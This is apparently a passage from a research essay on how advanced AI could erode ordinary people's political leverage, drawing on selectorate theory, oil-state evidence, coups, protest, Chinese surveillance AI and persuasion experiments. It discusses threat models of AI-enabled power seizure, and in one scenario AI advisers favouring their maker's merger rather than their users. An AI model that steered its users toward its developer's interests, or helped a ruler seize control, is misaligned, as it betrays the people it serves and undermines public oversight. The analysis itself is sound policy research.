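Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that people have time to acquire a stake in the AI economy before their labour loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues, however, write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their theory is also harder to test than Drago and Laine's, since almost any increase in the use of AI could count as an early stage of disempowerment. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. These measures would at least make the theory more precise.

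### How far AI must replace people

Both arguments depend on AI replacing people almost completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed a lot of human help, workers would keep much of their leverage. Drago and Laine themselves say that if even a small fraction of people remained economically useful, states and companies would have a reason to invest in people to develop exceptional talent.

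In April 2025, Drago and Laine thought that people working with AI would outperform AI alone for at least a few years. They based this partly on the work of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Drago and Laine expected AI to take longer to master vague tasks that require a lot of context than the well-defined tasks METR uses, but people working with AI may still lose their advantage sooner than they hoped.

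### Could votes replace work?

People can have power without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. If most people lost their jobs, they could vote to tax the AI companies and live on the proceeds. Drago and Laine mention that people without jobs would also have more time for politics.

Keeping everyone comfortable might also cost very little. If AI increased a country's output tenfold and its population stayed the same, a tenth of the new output could give everyone today's average income. A government that had lost its selfish reasons to help people might still do so out of decency or habit.

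Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and that nobody should feel secure in an arrangement in which they have no power. 80,000 Hours worries that very rapid progress could also leave elections with little influence over events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, a government elected for four years would hold office through forty years' worth of technological progress before voters could remove it.

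This is a serious problem, but a legislature can act between elections, and voters who saw the change coming could elect one willing to do so. More worryingly, a vote matters only if somebody enforces the result. Pensioners can rely on human police, judges and soldiers, who expect to grow old themselves, but machines in those jobs would do whatever their controller told them to. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. They point out that Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and that few countries are like it. Voting may therefore protect people who already live in strong democracies, but it offers little protection to everyone else.

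### Could everyone own a share?

If income will come from owning AI, one response is to give everyone a share. Drago and Laine suggest a national fund that would hold stakes in highly automated companies and pay a fixed percentage directly to citizens. Norway's national fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, is worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, so that people stay at the top of the economy.

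Beren Millidge, whose argument Kulveit and colleagues summarise, doubts that owning capital is enough to keep power when the economy is growing fast. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and most people would be satisfied with that. The aristocrats also owned land instead of factories, whereas a public fund with a stake in every company, including each new one, would not be left behind in the same way.

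Setting up such a fund may be harder than designing it. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which attributes the great reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics rather than to deliberate political choice. A national fund would do nothing for people in countries without successful AI companies, and Drago and Laine expect governments to struggle to extend the payments to foreigners.

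If the government runs the fund, people will depend on it for their income, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Voting shares that people hold in their own names would be safer. But a share is a legal claim, and the ruler in Two Palaces, who needs no human police or judges, could cancel it. Spreading ownership therefore seems to protect people better against poverty than against tyranny.

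### Could AI defend its users?

People might keep their influence if each had an AI system that acted on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" that would represent people faithfully and keep up with competitors that humans could not match. Drago and Laine want to align AI with individual users, and imagine agents that earn an income for them. Operator alignment makes this possible in principle, but only if the system follows the user's instructions rather than someone else's.

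But an AI adviser might favour the company that made it. In the Apex scenario from 80,000 Hours, the president tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival. Citizens' AI advisers, mostly cheaper versions of the two companies' models, argue persuasively that the merger is good for the country.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Loyal, superintelligent advisers would help people keep up, but people would still need time to think, and courts and parliaments would still run on their own schedules. People could avoid these delays by letting the AI decide for them, but they would then give up the control that the advisers were meant to protect.

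Good advice from AI would not give people leverage either. A perfect adviser could tell workers what to demand and help millions of them organise, but they would still need something to withhold. AI advisers would be most useful if people used them to strengthen their institutions while their work was still needed.

### Why dividing control would not be enough

If this view is even partly right, dividing control of AI among companies or states would not be enough to preserve people's leverage. It might make things worse, because competition drives companies and states to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries gave up part of the benefit of AI to keep people in charge, the countries whose people had the least power might end up with the most powerful economies. A single controller could keep people in work without falling behind rivals, but would not need to. Giving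 AI to individuals, as Zuckerberg proposes, would help more than adding companies, provided that those individuals also owned computing power or shares to bargain with.

Those who want democracies to lead in AI should worry about how they do it, because a democracy that automated its economy, civil service and army as fast as possible might beat its rivals but leave its government with no reason except elections to listen to its citizens. Amodei's coalition could guard against this by requiring its members to give their citizens ownership of AI as well as a share of its benefits.

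Joint control could help, because states could agree to replace people with AI more slowly, even if none of them would dare to do so alone. But they might not want such an agreement, since a government may not see its own people's weakness as a danger.

People could also lose leverage without a coup or a war. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. An audit for secret loyalties might find nothing wrong, since every system could be loyal to its official user. Without an invasion or a dissolved parliament, people might not recognize when to resist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. In Two Budgets, workers who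 wanted a guaranteed share in the AI companies would do much better to demand it while a strike could still cost the state a third of its revenue.

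## Whether rulers depend on the people they rule

A strike gives workers leverage only if someone needs their work. Much of the fear of AI-enabled oppression depends on a similar claim, that past rulers held back from tyranny because they needed many people to cooperate. If rulers held back mainly because of law, religion or habit, replacing soldiers and officials with AI might change less than people fear.

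Being needed gives people leverage over their rulers only if they can refuse to cooperate as a group, which rulers try hard to prevent. Slave owners depended on their slaves' work, and most freed no one. Peasants fed the kingdoms of Europe for centuries without any say in how their kings governed. Dependence alone was not enough to make rulers give way, and it is more plausible that they did so when the people they needed could refuse together.

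### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory tries to explain how a ruler's need for supporters affects everyone else. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as the people who have an institutional say in choosing leaders. A leader's winning coalition is part of this group. In an American presidential election, it consists of the voters who give a candidate a majority in the Electoral College. In a dictatorship, it may be a few generals, police chiefs and businessmen. A leader can reward supporters with private goods that only they receive, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and honest courts.

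Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on rewards. He can divide it among his supporters, or spend it on public goods that are worth $20,000 to each person in the country. His best choice depends on how many supporters he needs:

| Supporters needed | Cash for each supporter | Value of public goods to each supporter | Better way to please them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Public goods |
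| 50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Either |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $20,000 | Cash |
| 10 | $100 million | $20,000 | Cash |

A ruler who needs 100,000 supporters provides clean water even if he cares only about staying in power. On these figures, staying in power no longer gives him a reason to provide it once he needs fewer than 50,000 supporters, long before he can rule without any.

The theory also explains why supporters may be cheap. Suppose the winning coalition has *W* members, drawn from a selectorate of *S*, and the budget is *R*. In a simplified version, a supporter who deserts to a challenger has a *W*/*S* chance of joining the new coalition, and would then receive *R*/*W*. Deserting is therefore worth *R*/*S* to him on average, and the ruler has to pay him only slightly more than that to stay. A ruler with $1 billion who chooses 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million has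 to pay each a little over $1,000, and can keep nearly all of the money. If he has to choose them from 2,000 aristocrats, he has to pay each a little over $500,000. Stalin's subordinates may have been so submissive because the communists had opened high office to almost anyone, so he could easily replace them.

AI could therefore let rulers offer their supporters less in return for loyalty, even before it makes those supporters unnecessary, because officials who know that a machine could do their jobs have little bargaining power.

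Political scientists dispute the evidence for the theory. Its proponents argued in a 2003 book that most of the effects of democracy are really effects of a large winning coalition. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) replied that the book's statistical method produced omitted variable bias, which means it could credit coalition size with the effects of something else. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues 2008) accepted this criticism but presented new tests and maintained that coalition size still predicts which goods leaders provide. Jessica Weeks also objects that members of a small coalition often have power of their own and may survive the ruler's fall.

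Rulers who need the support of a large coalition usually also face elections, courts and a free press, so it is hard to find out which of these four things protects people. AI could allow a country to have some of them without the others. For example, a country might go on holding elections after machines had replaced everyone who enforces the results. No country in the data was like that, so we could not learn how its government would behave by improving the statistical analysis.

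### Mass armies

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies tend to become more equal when a larger share of their people serve in war. For example, Britain gave the vote to almost all men in 1918, after conscripting many who did not have it, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 while men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such war, and the Soviet Union under Stalin had an enormous army but no free elections. Scholars still disagree about how much conscription helped democracy to spread.

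The effect of mass armies on taxes is easier to measure. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass mobilisation for war led to demands for higher taxes on the wealthy, to share the burdens of war more fairly. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage studied eight countries during the First World War and planned to follow them over a longer period, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*. They also planned to search parliamentary debates and newspapers for the demands their theory predicts. Michigan Radio reports that their tax data eventually covered 20 countries over two centuries.

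Scheve and Stasavage found little evidence that democratisation caused high taxes on the rich, even though poor voters can use the vote to tax the rich in peacetime, according to EuropeNow's review of their book *Taxing the Rich*. This gives some reason to doubt that voters will tax AI companies once people have lost their jobs.

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, dispute part of the explanation. They analysed up to 18 countries and argue that war sets off a class conflict, because the rich expect to lose wealth in the war and want lower taxes. They find that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If so, people whom rulers depend on can still fail to win concessions from a rich elite, and the owners of advanced AI might be extremely rich.

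Scheve and Stasavage's explanation is also more about fairness than bargaining. Conscripts' supporters argued that people who had stayed at home and made money should pay for the war, and majorities agreed without conscripts having to threaten to stop fighting. The argument would lose its force if machines did the fighting, because there would be no sacrifice to compensate. According to a summary of their book posted by Canadians for Tax Fairness, technology has already weakened the argument, since wars now require fewer people.

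Losing this source of leverage has not been disastrous so far. Many rich democracies ended conscription decades ago and still have elections, public schools and pensions. But their governments still need workers and taxpayers, so this does not show what would happen if they no longer needed them either.

### Oil revenue

Oil states are the closest comparison to a government that relies on revenue from AI. Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies. The usual explanation is that oil lets a ruler keep taxes low and spend more on buying support.

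Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that oil states differed from other countries in lasting ways that would make them less democratic with or without oil. So they compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that relying on natural resources made countries less democratic. Most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined had become more democratic.

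*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person count as producers. The effect remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time, as Haber and Menaldo had. They also pointed out that a rise in democracy among oil states does not show that oil had no effect, because countries without oil had made much more progress.

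Until the late 1960s, a few international companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross conclude that oil became an obstacle to democracy when governments got control of the money.

This seems right, though *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) acknowledges considerable disagreement about the mechanisms. If it is, nationalising AI companies could be dangerous even if the government did it to stop the companies from becoming too powerful. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid that danger, but the public would not get the money. The national fund that Drago and Laine propose would be better than either option, as long as the ruler could not raid it.

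People sometimes overstate the comparison with oil states. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states whose oil revenue leaves most of their citizens in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on their citizens. These two cases suggest that a government with independent revenue may keep its people fairly comfortable and still give them little say. It might treat them worse if machines could put down any revolt, because it would no longer need to buy their acquiescence.

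The evidence is mostly about whether dictatorships become democratic, with much less on whether democracies collapse when they grow rich from oil. The United States and Canada were both significant oil producers by 1960, and both have remained democracies. A democracy that began to rely on AI revenue would at least start with courts and elections.

### Why soldiers join coups

A ruler also depends on people who could overthrow him. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of all coups fail. Success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to appear in control and make victory look inevitable. Choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

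A soldier may therefore join plotters he dislikes. Suppose he gets 10 points for backing the government if it survives, none for backing the plotters if they win, and −30 for backing whichever side loses. If the plotters' chance of winning is *p*, backing the government is worth 10 − 40*p* and backing the plotters is worth 30*p* − 30. He will join them if he thinks their chance is above about 57 per cent. An army of such soldiers could install a government that none of them wanted.

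Davidson told AXRP about a tactic Singh describes, in which coup plotters gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup and wait to see whether anybody objects. Each commander may stay silent because the others do.

So a ruler depends less on what his soldiers want than on what they expect each other to do. This makes a human army a weaker protection against tyranny than it first appears, and machines might sometimes be better. A robot that had to confirm its orders with a court and a legislature would not join the winning side out of fear. But if the robots simply obeyed whoever was in command, captains and sergeants could no longer start a coup. Singh found that coups came from the middle and bottom of armies as well as from the top. In an automated army, only the people who command or program it could start one, and a dictator who controlled those people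 would be free of one of the main dangers to his rule.

Mitchell Sutton, in his review of Singh's book, praises its data and notes that Singh based his case studies mainly on research in Ghana. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, so the evidence applies mainly to countries where nobody is sure what the army will do.

### Crowds and the people sent to stop them

Ordinary people without weapons have also brought down governments. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or free a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded almost twice as often as the violent ones, a result that surprised Chenoweth, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*.

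Peace Magazine attributes the greater success of nonviolent campaigns mostly to their size. More people will join a movement if they are less likely to die, and police and soldiers are less willing to shoot unarmed protesters. A campaign is also more likely to succeed when members of the security forces change sides. Part of the difference in success may arise because organisers choose nonviolence where they already expect soldiers to hesitate, but the soldiers' hesitation would still be important in those cases.

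Human forces often kill some protesters, but they seem less willing to massacre people who do not fight back. According to Peace Science Digest, 80 per cent of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 faced some lethal violence, as have 92 per cent since 2007. Between 1955 and 2013, governments carried out mass killings against 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones. Machines would have no reluctance to massacre peaceful protesters unless somebody built it into them.

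Nonviolent resistance has become less effective. Peace Magazine reports that since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth blames the decline on cleverer governments and changes in the movements. Waging Nonviolence (2017) explains that governments have learned to strengthen elites' loyalty, infiltrate and divide the opposition, and defend their claims to legitimacy. More movements now include people who fight or destroy property, and many groups adopting nonviolent methods may lack the skills to use them well.

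Most of this decline happened before AI could have replaced any soldiers, though AI surveillance may have contributed since. This suggests that rulers can become harder to remove even while they still need people. The decline also fits selectorate theory fairly well, because a government that works to keep its elites loyal evidently thinks it needs them.

### The narrow corridor

Even if dependence on people makes rulers behave better, a state may depend on them too much. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty requires a strong state as well as a strong society. Borrowing Hobbes's name for the state, they call one that cannot keep order an Absent Leviathan and one that dominates its society a Despotic Leviathan. In the narrow corridor between them, state and society restrain each other, producing a Shackled Leviathan. The two have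 to keep growing stronger together, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to AI. They think the corridor is narrow partly because the state and society both constantly try to expand their power, and partly because new technology can strengthen one without the other. Industrialisation, for example, strengthened society. They cite Van Noort, who argued that manufacturing employment makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining.

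AI could push countries out of the corridor in either direction. Bullock and colleagues use the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of legibility, that a government can regulate only what it can measure. AI that analysed huge streams of data could let a government follow what each person does. It could also take over decisions from officials, some of whom use their discretion to soften harsh rules. Conversely, AI could help private groups coordinate so well that the state could no longer govern them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, Hammond expects slower governments to fragment or retreat to a few core tasks unless they adapt.

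A government that could do nothing without the consent of every armed group would depend on its people completely, but it couldn't protect any of them from the others. This complicates the case for giving everyone powerful AI. Bullock and colleagues want technical safeguards, human oversight inside agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in government, which they hope would let both the government and its citizens gain from AI.

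The theory does not specify how wide the corridor is, and it is hard to test. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to place countries on Acemoglu and Robinson's map. The United States ends up inside the corridor, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, much as one would expect from the book. But the language models may have learned this from the book and discussions of it, so the exercise illustrates the theory better than it tests it. The paper also describes state power in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, although Mobutu did not become president until 1965.

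### How many people would an automated state need?

The historical comparison is strongest where AI, like oil, would give a government money it does not have to ask its people for. It is also fairly strong where machines would replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. The evidence from mass armies is weaker because it may reflect concerns about fairness more than rulers' need for their people.

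But every ruler in these studies needed people. The oil monarchies still need soldiers, and the states whose soldiers refused to fire on a crowd also needed taxpayers. Advanced AI could remove both needs at once, which might be much worse for people than removing only one. The outcome could also be better than these cases suggest, because democracies can make rules about AI before they depend on it, a chance the world's dictatorships did not have with oil.

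A statistical study like Andersen and Ross's will come too late to settle this. They had about thirty years of data from after the nationalisations. By the time anyone has that much data on governments funded by AI, workers might have no bargaining power left.

It is unclear how many people an automated army or ministry would still need. Robots need mechanics, spare parts and electricity, and someone has to decide what a ministry should do when its rules conflict. No army or ministry has automated enough of its work to show how many people these tasks would take, and Davidson gave no estimate on AXRP.

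Counting an army's staff could be a misleading way to measure how much its commander depends on them. An army with a staff of 5,000 might stop working if fifty network engineers refused to come in, or it might carry on for months after all 5,000 had left. A more useful measure would cover the smallest group whose refusal would stop the army, how long the army could run without them, and how quickly its commander could replace them. Governments could start to find out now by sending home the staff of a partly automated system for a week and seeing what breaks.

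If a ruler still needed the cooperation of 100,000 people, the fear that rulers will soon need nobody would be premature. If he needed only 1,000, they might still refuse a monstrous order, but he would choose them for their loyalty and could afford to pay them extremely well. He would also have no selfish reason to provide clean water for everyone else. The public could therefore lose most of its leverage well before the ruler could do without soldiers and officials altogether.

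## What AI has done for repression so far

Rulers still need police, but AI already seems to help some police forces prevent protests. The best-known evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied police purchases of facial recognition in China. It covers one narrow kind of AI used by one government, and its data end in 2020, before any government had AI like today's language models.

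### Facial recognition and protest in China

The economists collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these to contracts between local police and facial-recognition companies. When a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) had more unrest than usual, its police bought more facial recognition the next quarter.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police, which could explain this pattern. The economists therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A storm may keep protesters at home, or cause hardship that brings them out, but it is unlikely to affect police purchases in other ways. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a prefecture would have some too. Police also bought more facial recognition after this weather-related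 unrest, so the unrest probably caused the purchases.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that favoured unrest. Such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less where police had built up one standard deviation more facial recognition (a standard deviation measures how much prefectures typically differ). For example, weather that would otherwise have led to eight extra incidents led to about six. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, but cameras and facial recognition together cut the weather's effect by at least half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies did not weaken the weather's effect, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run prefectures buying more technology.

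The size of the effect is very uncertain. The margin of error around the main estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI lets a government control people with a smaller staff. But the police still needed officers to make arrests, and those officers could refuse.

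The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, perhaps because companies could reuse what they learned from police data. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. In this case repression seems to have paid for some innovation, which should worry anyone who expects dictatorships to fall behind in AI because they stifle it.

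### Sales to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. After accounting for the pattern of China's other high-technology exports, the paper finds that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. It finds no such bias in American exports.

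Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less free and fair at the same time. The AI may not have caused the decline in elections, because a government determined to stay in power might buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year. The data also do not record how governments used what they bought.

Mature democracies also buy a lot of surveillance AI. In a sample of the 100 largest economies, they averaged 18.2 purchases, compared with 8.5 for the other countries, partly because they tend to be richer. Their elections did not get worse when they bought Chinese systems. This suggests that the technology's effect depends heavily on whether courts and voters can restrain the people who use it.

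In democracies, checks on the police do not always work in time to prevent harm. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to an image of the thief. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based only on such a match. Someone wrongly arrested this way in a dictatorship would be much less likely to win a change in the rules.

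### Arrests instead of clinics

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the fact that dictators do not know who really opposes them, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions. A dictator who cannot identify his most determined opponents can provide public goods to give moderates less reason to join them. If surveillance identifies those opponents, he can arrest them instead of providing those goods.

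Suppose a county government fears a protest that a hundred residents would be willing to organise. Jailing or closely watching a suspect costs $1,000, and a clinic that would keep most other residents content costs $2 million. If the police can only narrow their search to 5,000 suspects, repression costs $5 million and the clinic is cheaper. If surveillance narrows the search to 500, repression costs $500,000, and the government no longer has a selfish reason to build the clinic. A government could therefore provide fewer public goods even if the ruler's winning coalition stayed the same size.

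Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that reached different counties at different times. Once the system was complete, counties spent more on public security, arrested more activists, and spent less on welfare and other public goods than they would have without it. The results held when Xu compared counties that had been similar beforehand, a check against the possibility that the government had chosen counties prone to unrest first.

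The early phases of Golden Shield consisted mostly of databases, internet monitoring and street cameras, and facial recognition came later. The study is therefore mainly about what a dictator does with better information. AI that could read everyone's messages would provide much more information. However, Xu's theory applies to dictatorships without oil or similar wealth. A government that was rich from AI could afford both public services and repression, though it would have little need to provide the services.

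Xu later found that digital surveillance, like surveillance by people, deters political participation. According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), which summarises a talk on this work, digital surveillance can expand quickly without much resistance because it is unobtrusive. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes people in China more likely to follow everyday rules, partly because they watch themselves and each other, but that this effect wears off as they get used to surveillance and reconsider the risk of punishment. If they are right, a government has to keep punishing people for surveillance to remain effective.

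### AI as a propagandist

A ruler who can persuade people has less need to arrest them. The largest test of whether AI persuades better than skilled humans comes from a democracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

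The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. AI still beat every group. The effects below are in points on the 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
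|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions studying its methods and practising against it. Messages with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and people were very bad at noticing which ones were false. A propagandist would therefore not need to find true claims.

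In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a chat on another subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to make anyone a lasting supporter of a government. But a government could hold the conversation the day before an election, or repeat it every week. Hackenburg and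 colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk. People may be much less receptive to a government they distrust. Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* reports that social media users in China have mocked official attempts at digital persuasion. A government could avoid this by hiding its role. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to converse with the public.

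If both sides in an election had equally persuasive AI, the effects might largely cancel out. But a dictator could stop the opposition from using it. In a democracy, the companies that make the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had access to them. AI also makes propagandists less dependent on human canvassers, who can refuse to repeat a lie or tell a journalist who asked them to. Robot soldiers would similarly make generals less dependent on troops who can refuse orders.

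### What surveillance misses

In November 2022, after a fire in Urumqi killed at least ten people, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns. China had perhaps the most extensive surveillance in the world, and it was especially intense in Xinjiang, the region that includes Urumqi. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for censors to find. The government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks, though the virus may have been spreading too fast to contain anyway. Police later used phone data to trace some protesters. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it probably made people more reluctant to join another.

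Sudden protests are hard to prevent because many participants have no plans to protest until they see others doing so. Even planned protests are hard to predict, because organisers are rare. Suppose a city of ten million people has 1,000 organisers, and an AI system flags 99 per cent of them and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. Arresting them all would make the government many new enemies, and investigating them all would require a lot of police. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how China still combines its digital systems with grassroots organisations.

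Autocrats also have economic reasons for restraint, because blocking the internet during a protest disrupts businesses that need it. Feldstein's *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* considers how such trade-offs limit what autocrats do, even as they use targeted surveillance, internet blocking and disinformation to keep crowds off the streets.

A ruler's officials may deceive him too. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the central government. When Covid appeared in Wuhan, local officials kept early cases out of the system. Better software would not have helped, because the people who entered the data had reasons to leave cases out.

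AI might make autocracies less secure. A system trained on censored newspapers, flattering reports and the messages of frightened people will tend to miss signs of trouble. The more the ruler punishes people for what it finds, the more carefully they will hide their opinions, and the less it will find. He may trust its answers more than he would trust an official's, and so discover a crisis too late. He would also depend on whoever maintains the system, who could use it to watch him or to hide a plot.

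This argument is plausible for present systems, but it gives the ruler's subjects limited comfort. A ruler who is surprised by a revolt may respond with more violence than one who saw it coming. More capable AI could also catch many of the lies in officials' reports by comparing them with satellite images, electricity use and private messages. Deceiving such a system would be much harder for a whole country than leaving cases off a form was for a few officials in Wuhan.

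### Learning about more capable systems

We can't safely extrapolate from these estimates to advanced AI. The figures in *AI-tocracy* imply that a prefecture would need about four standard deviations more facial recognition than average to cancel the effect of weather that favoured unrest. But advanced AI could also read what people write, decide whom to arrest and perhaps direct the machines that arrest them. The studies support the conclusion that better information helps governments repress people even when humans do the rest of the work. They cannot show what would happen if machines did all the work, because no government in the data had such machines.

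Better measurements could still reduce the uncertainty before then. *How authoritarianism transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, calls for more case studies and comparisons between countries. Researchers could repeat Xu's comparison as police forces adopt language models at different times, and check whether arrests rise and public services decline. They could also test persuasion over a year of weekly conversations, with a rival AI arguing the other side to only some of the participants.

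The most useful figures would be how many officers a police force needs to control a city, and how often officers reject an AI system's recommendation to arrest someone and whether the arrest goes ahead anyway. If a force keeps the same control with half as many officers, residents have lost some of their protection, even if arrests have not increased. Democracies could start publishing both figures now, since their police already use these systems.

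## Whether a lead in AI can become decisive

A government that uses AI to control its own people gains no advantage over other governments that do the same. Whether it could also dominate those governments depends on how large a lead in AI can grow and what a government could do with that lead.

Most views about who should control AI depend on whether a lead can become decisive. If no lead can, nobody can use AI to take over the world, and a state that falls behind has much less reason to start a war.

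*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls a strategic advantage decisive only if it lasts indefinitely. A state that was unbeatable for six months would not have such an advantage unless it used that time to stop its rivals from ever catching up.

### How a small lead could grow

Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He reasons that AI could go from roughly as capable as people to far more capable within months.

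Suppose two states improve their AI at the same rate, but one is a few months ahead. The leader's advantage is then the amount of progress that fits into the gap:

| Time in which capability doubles | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

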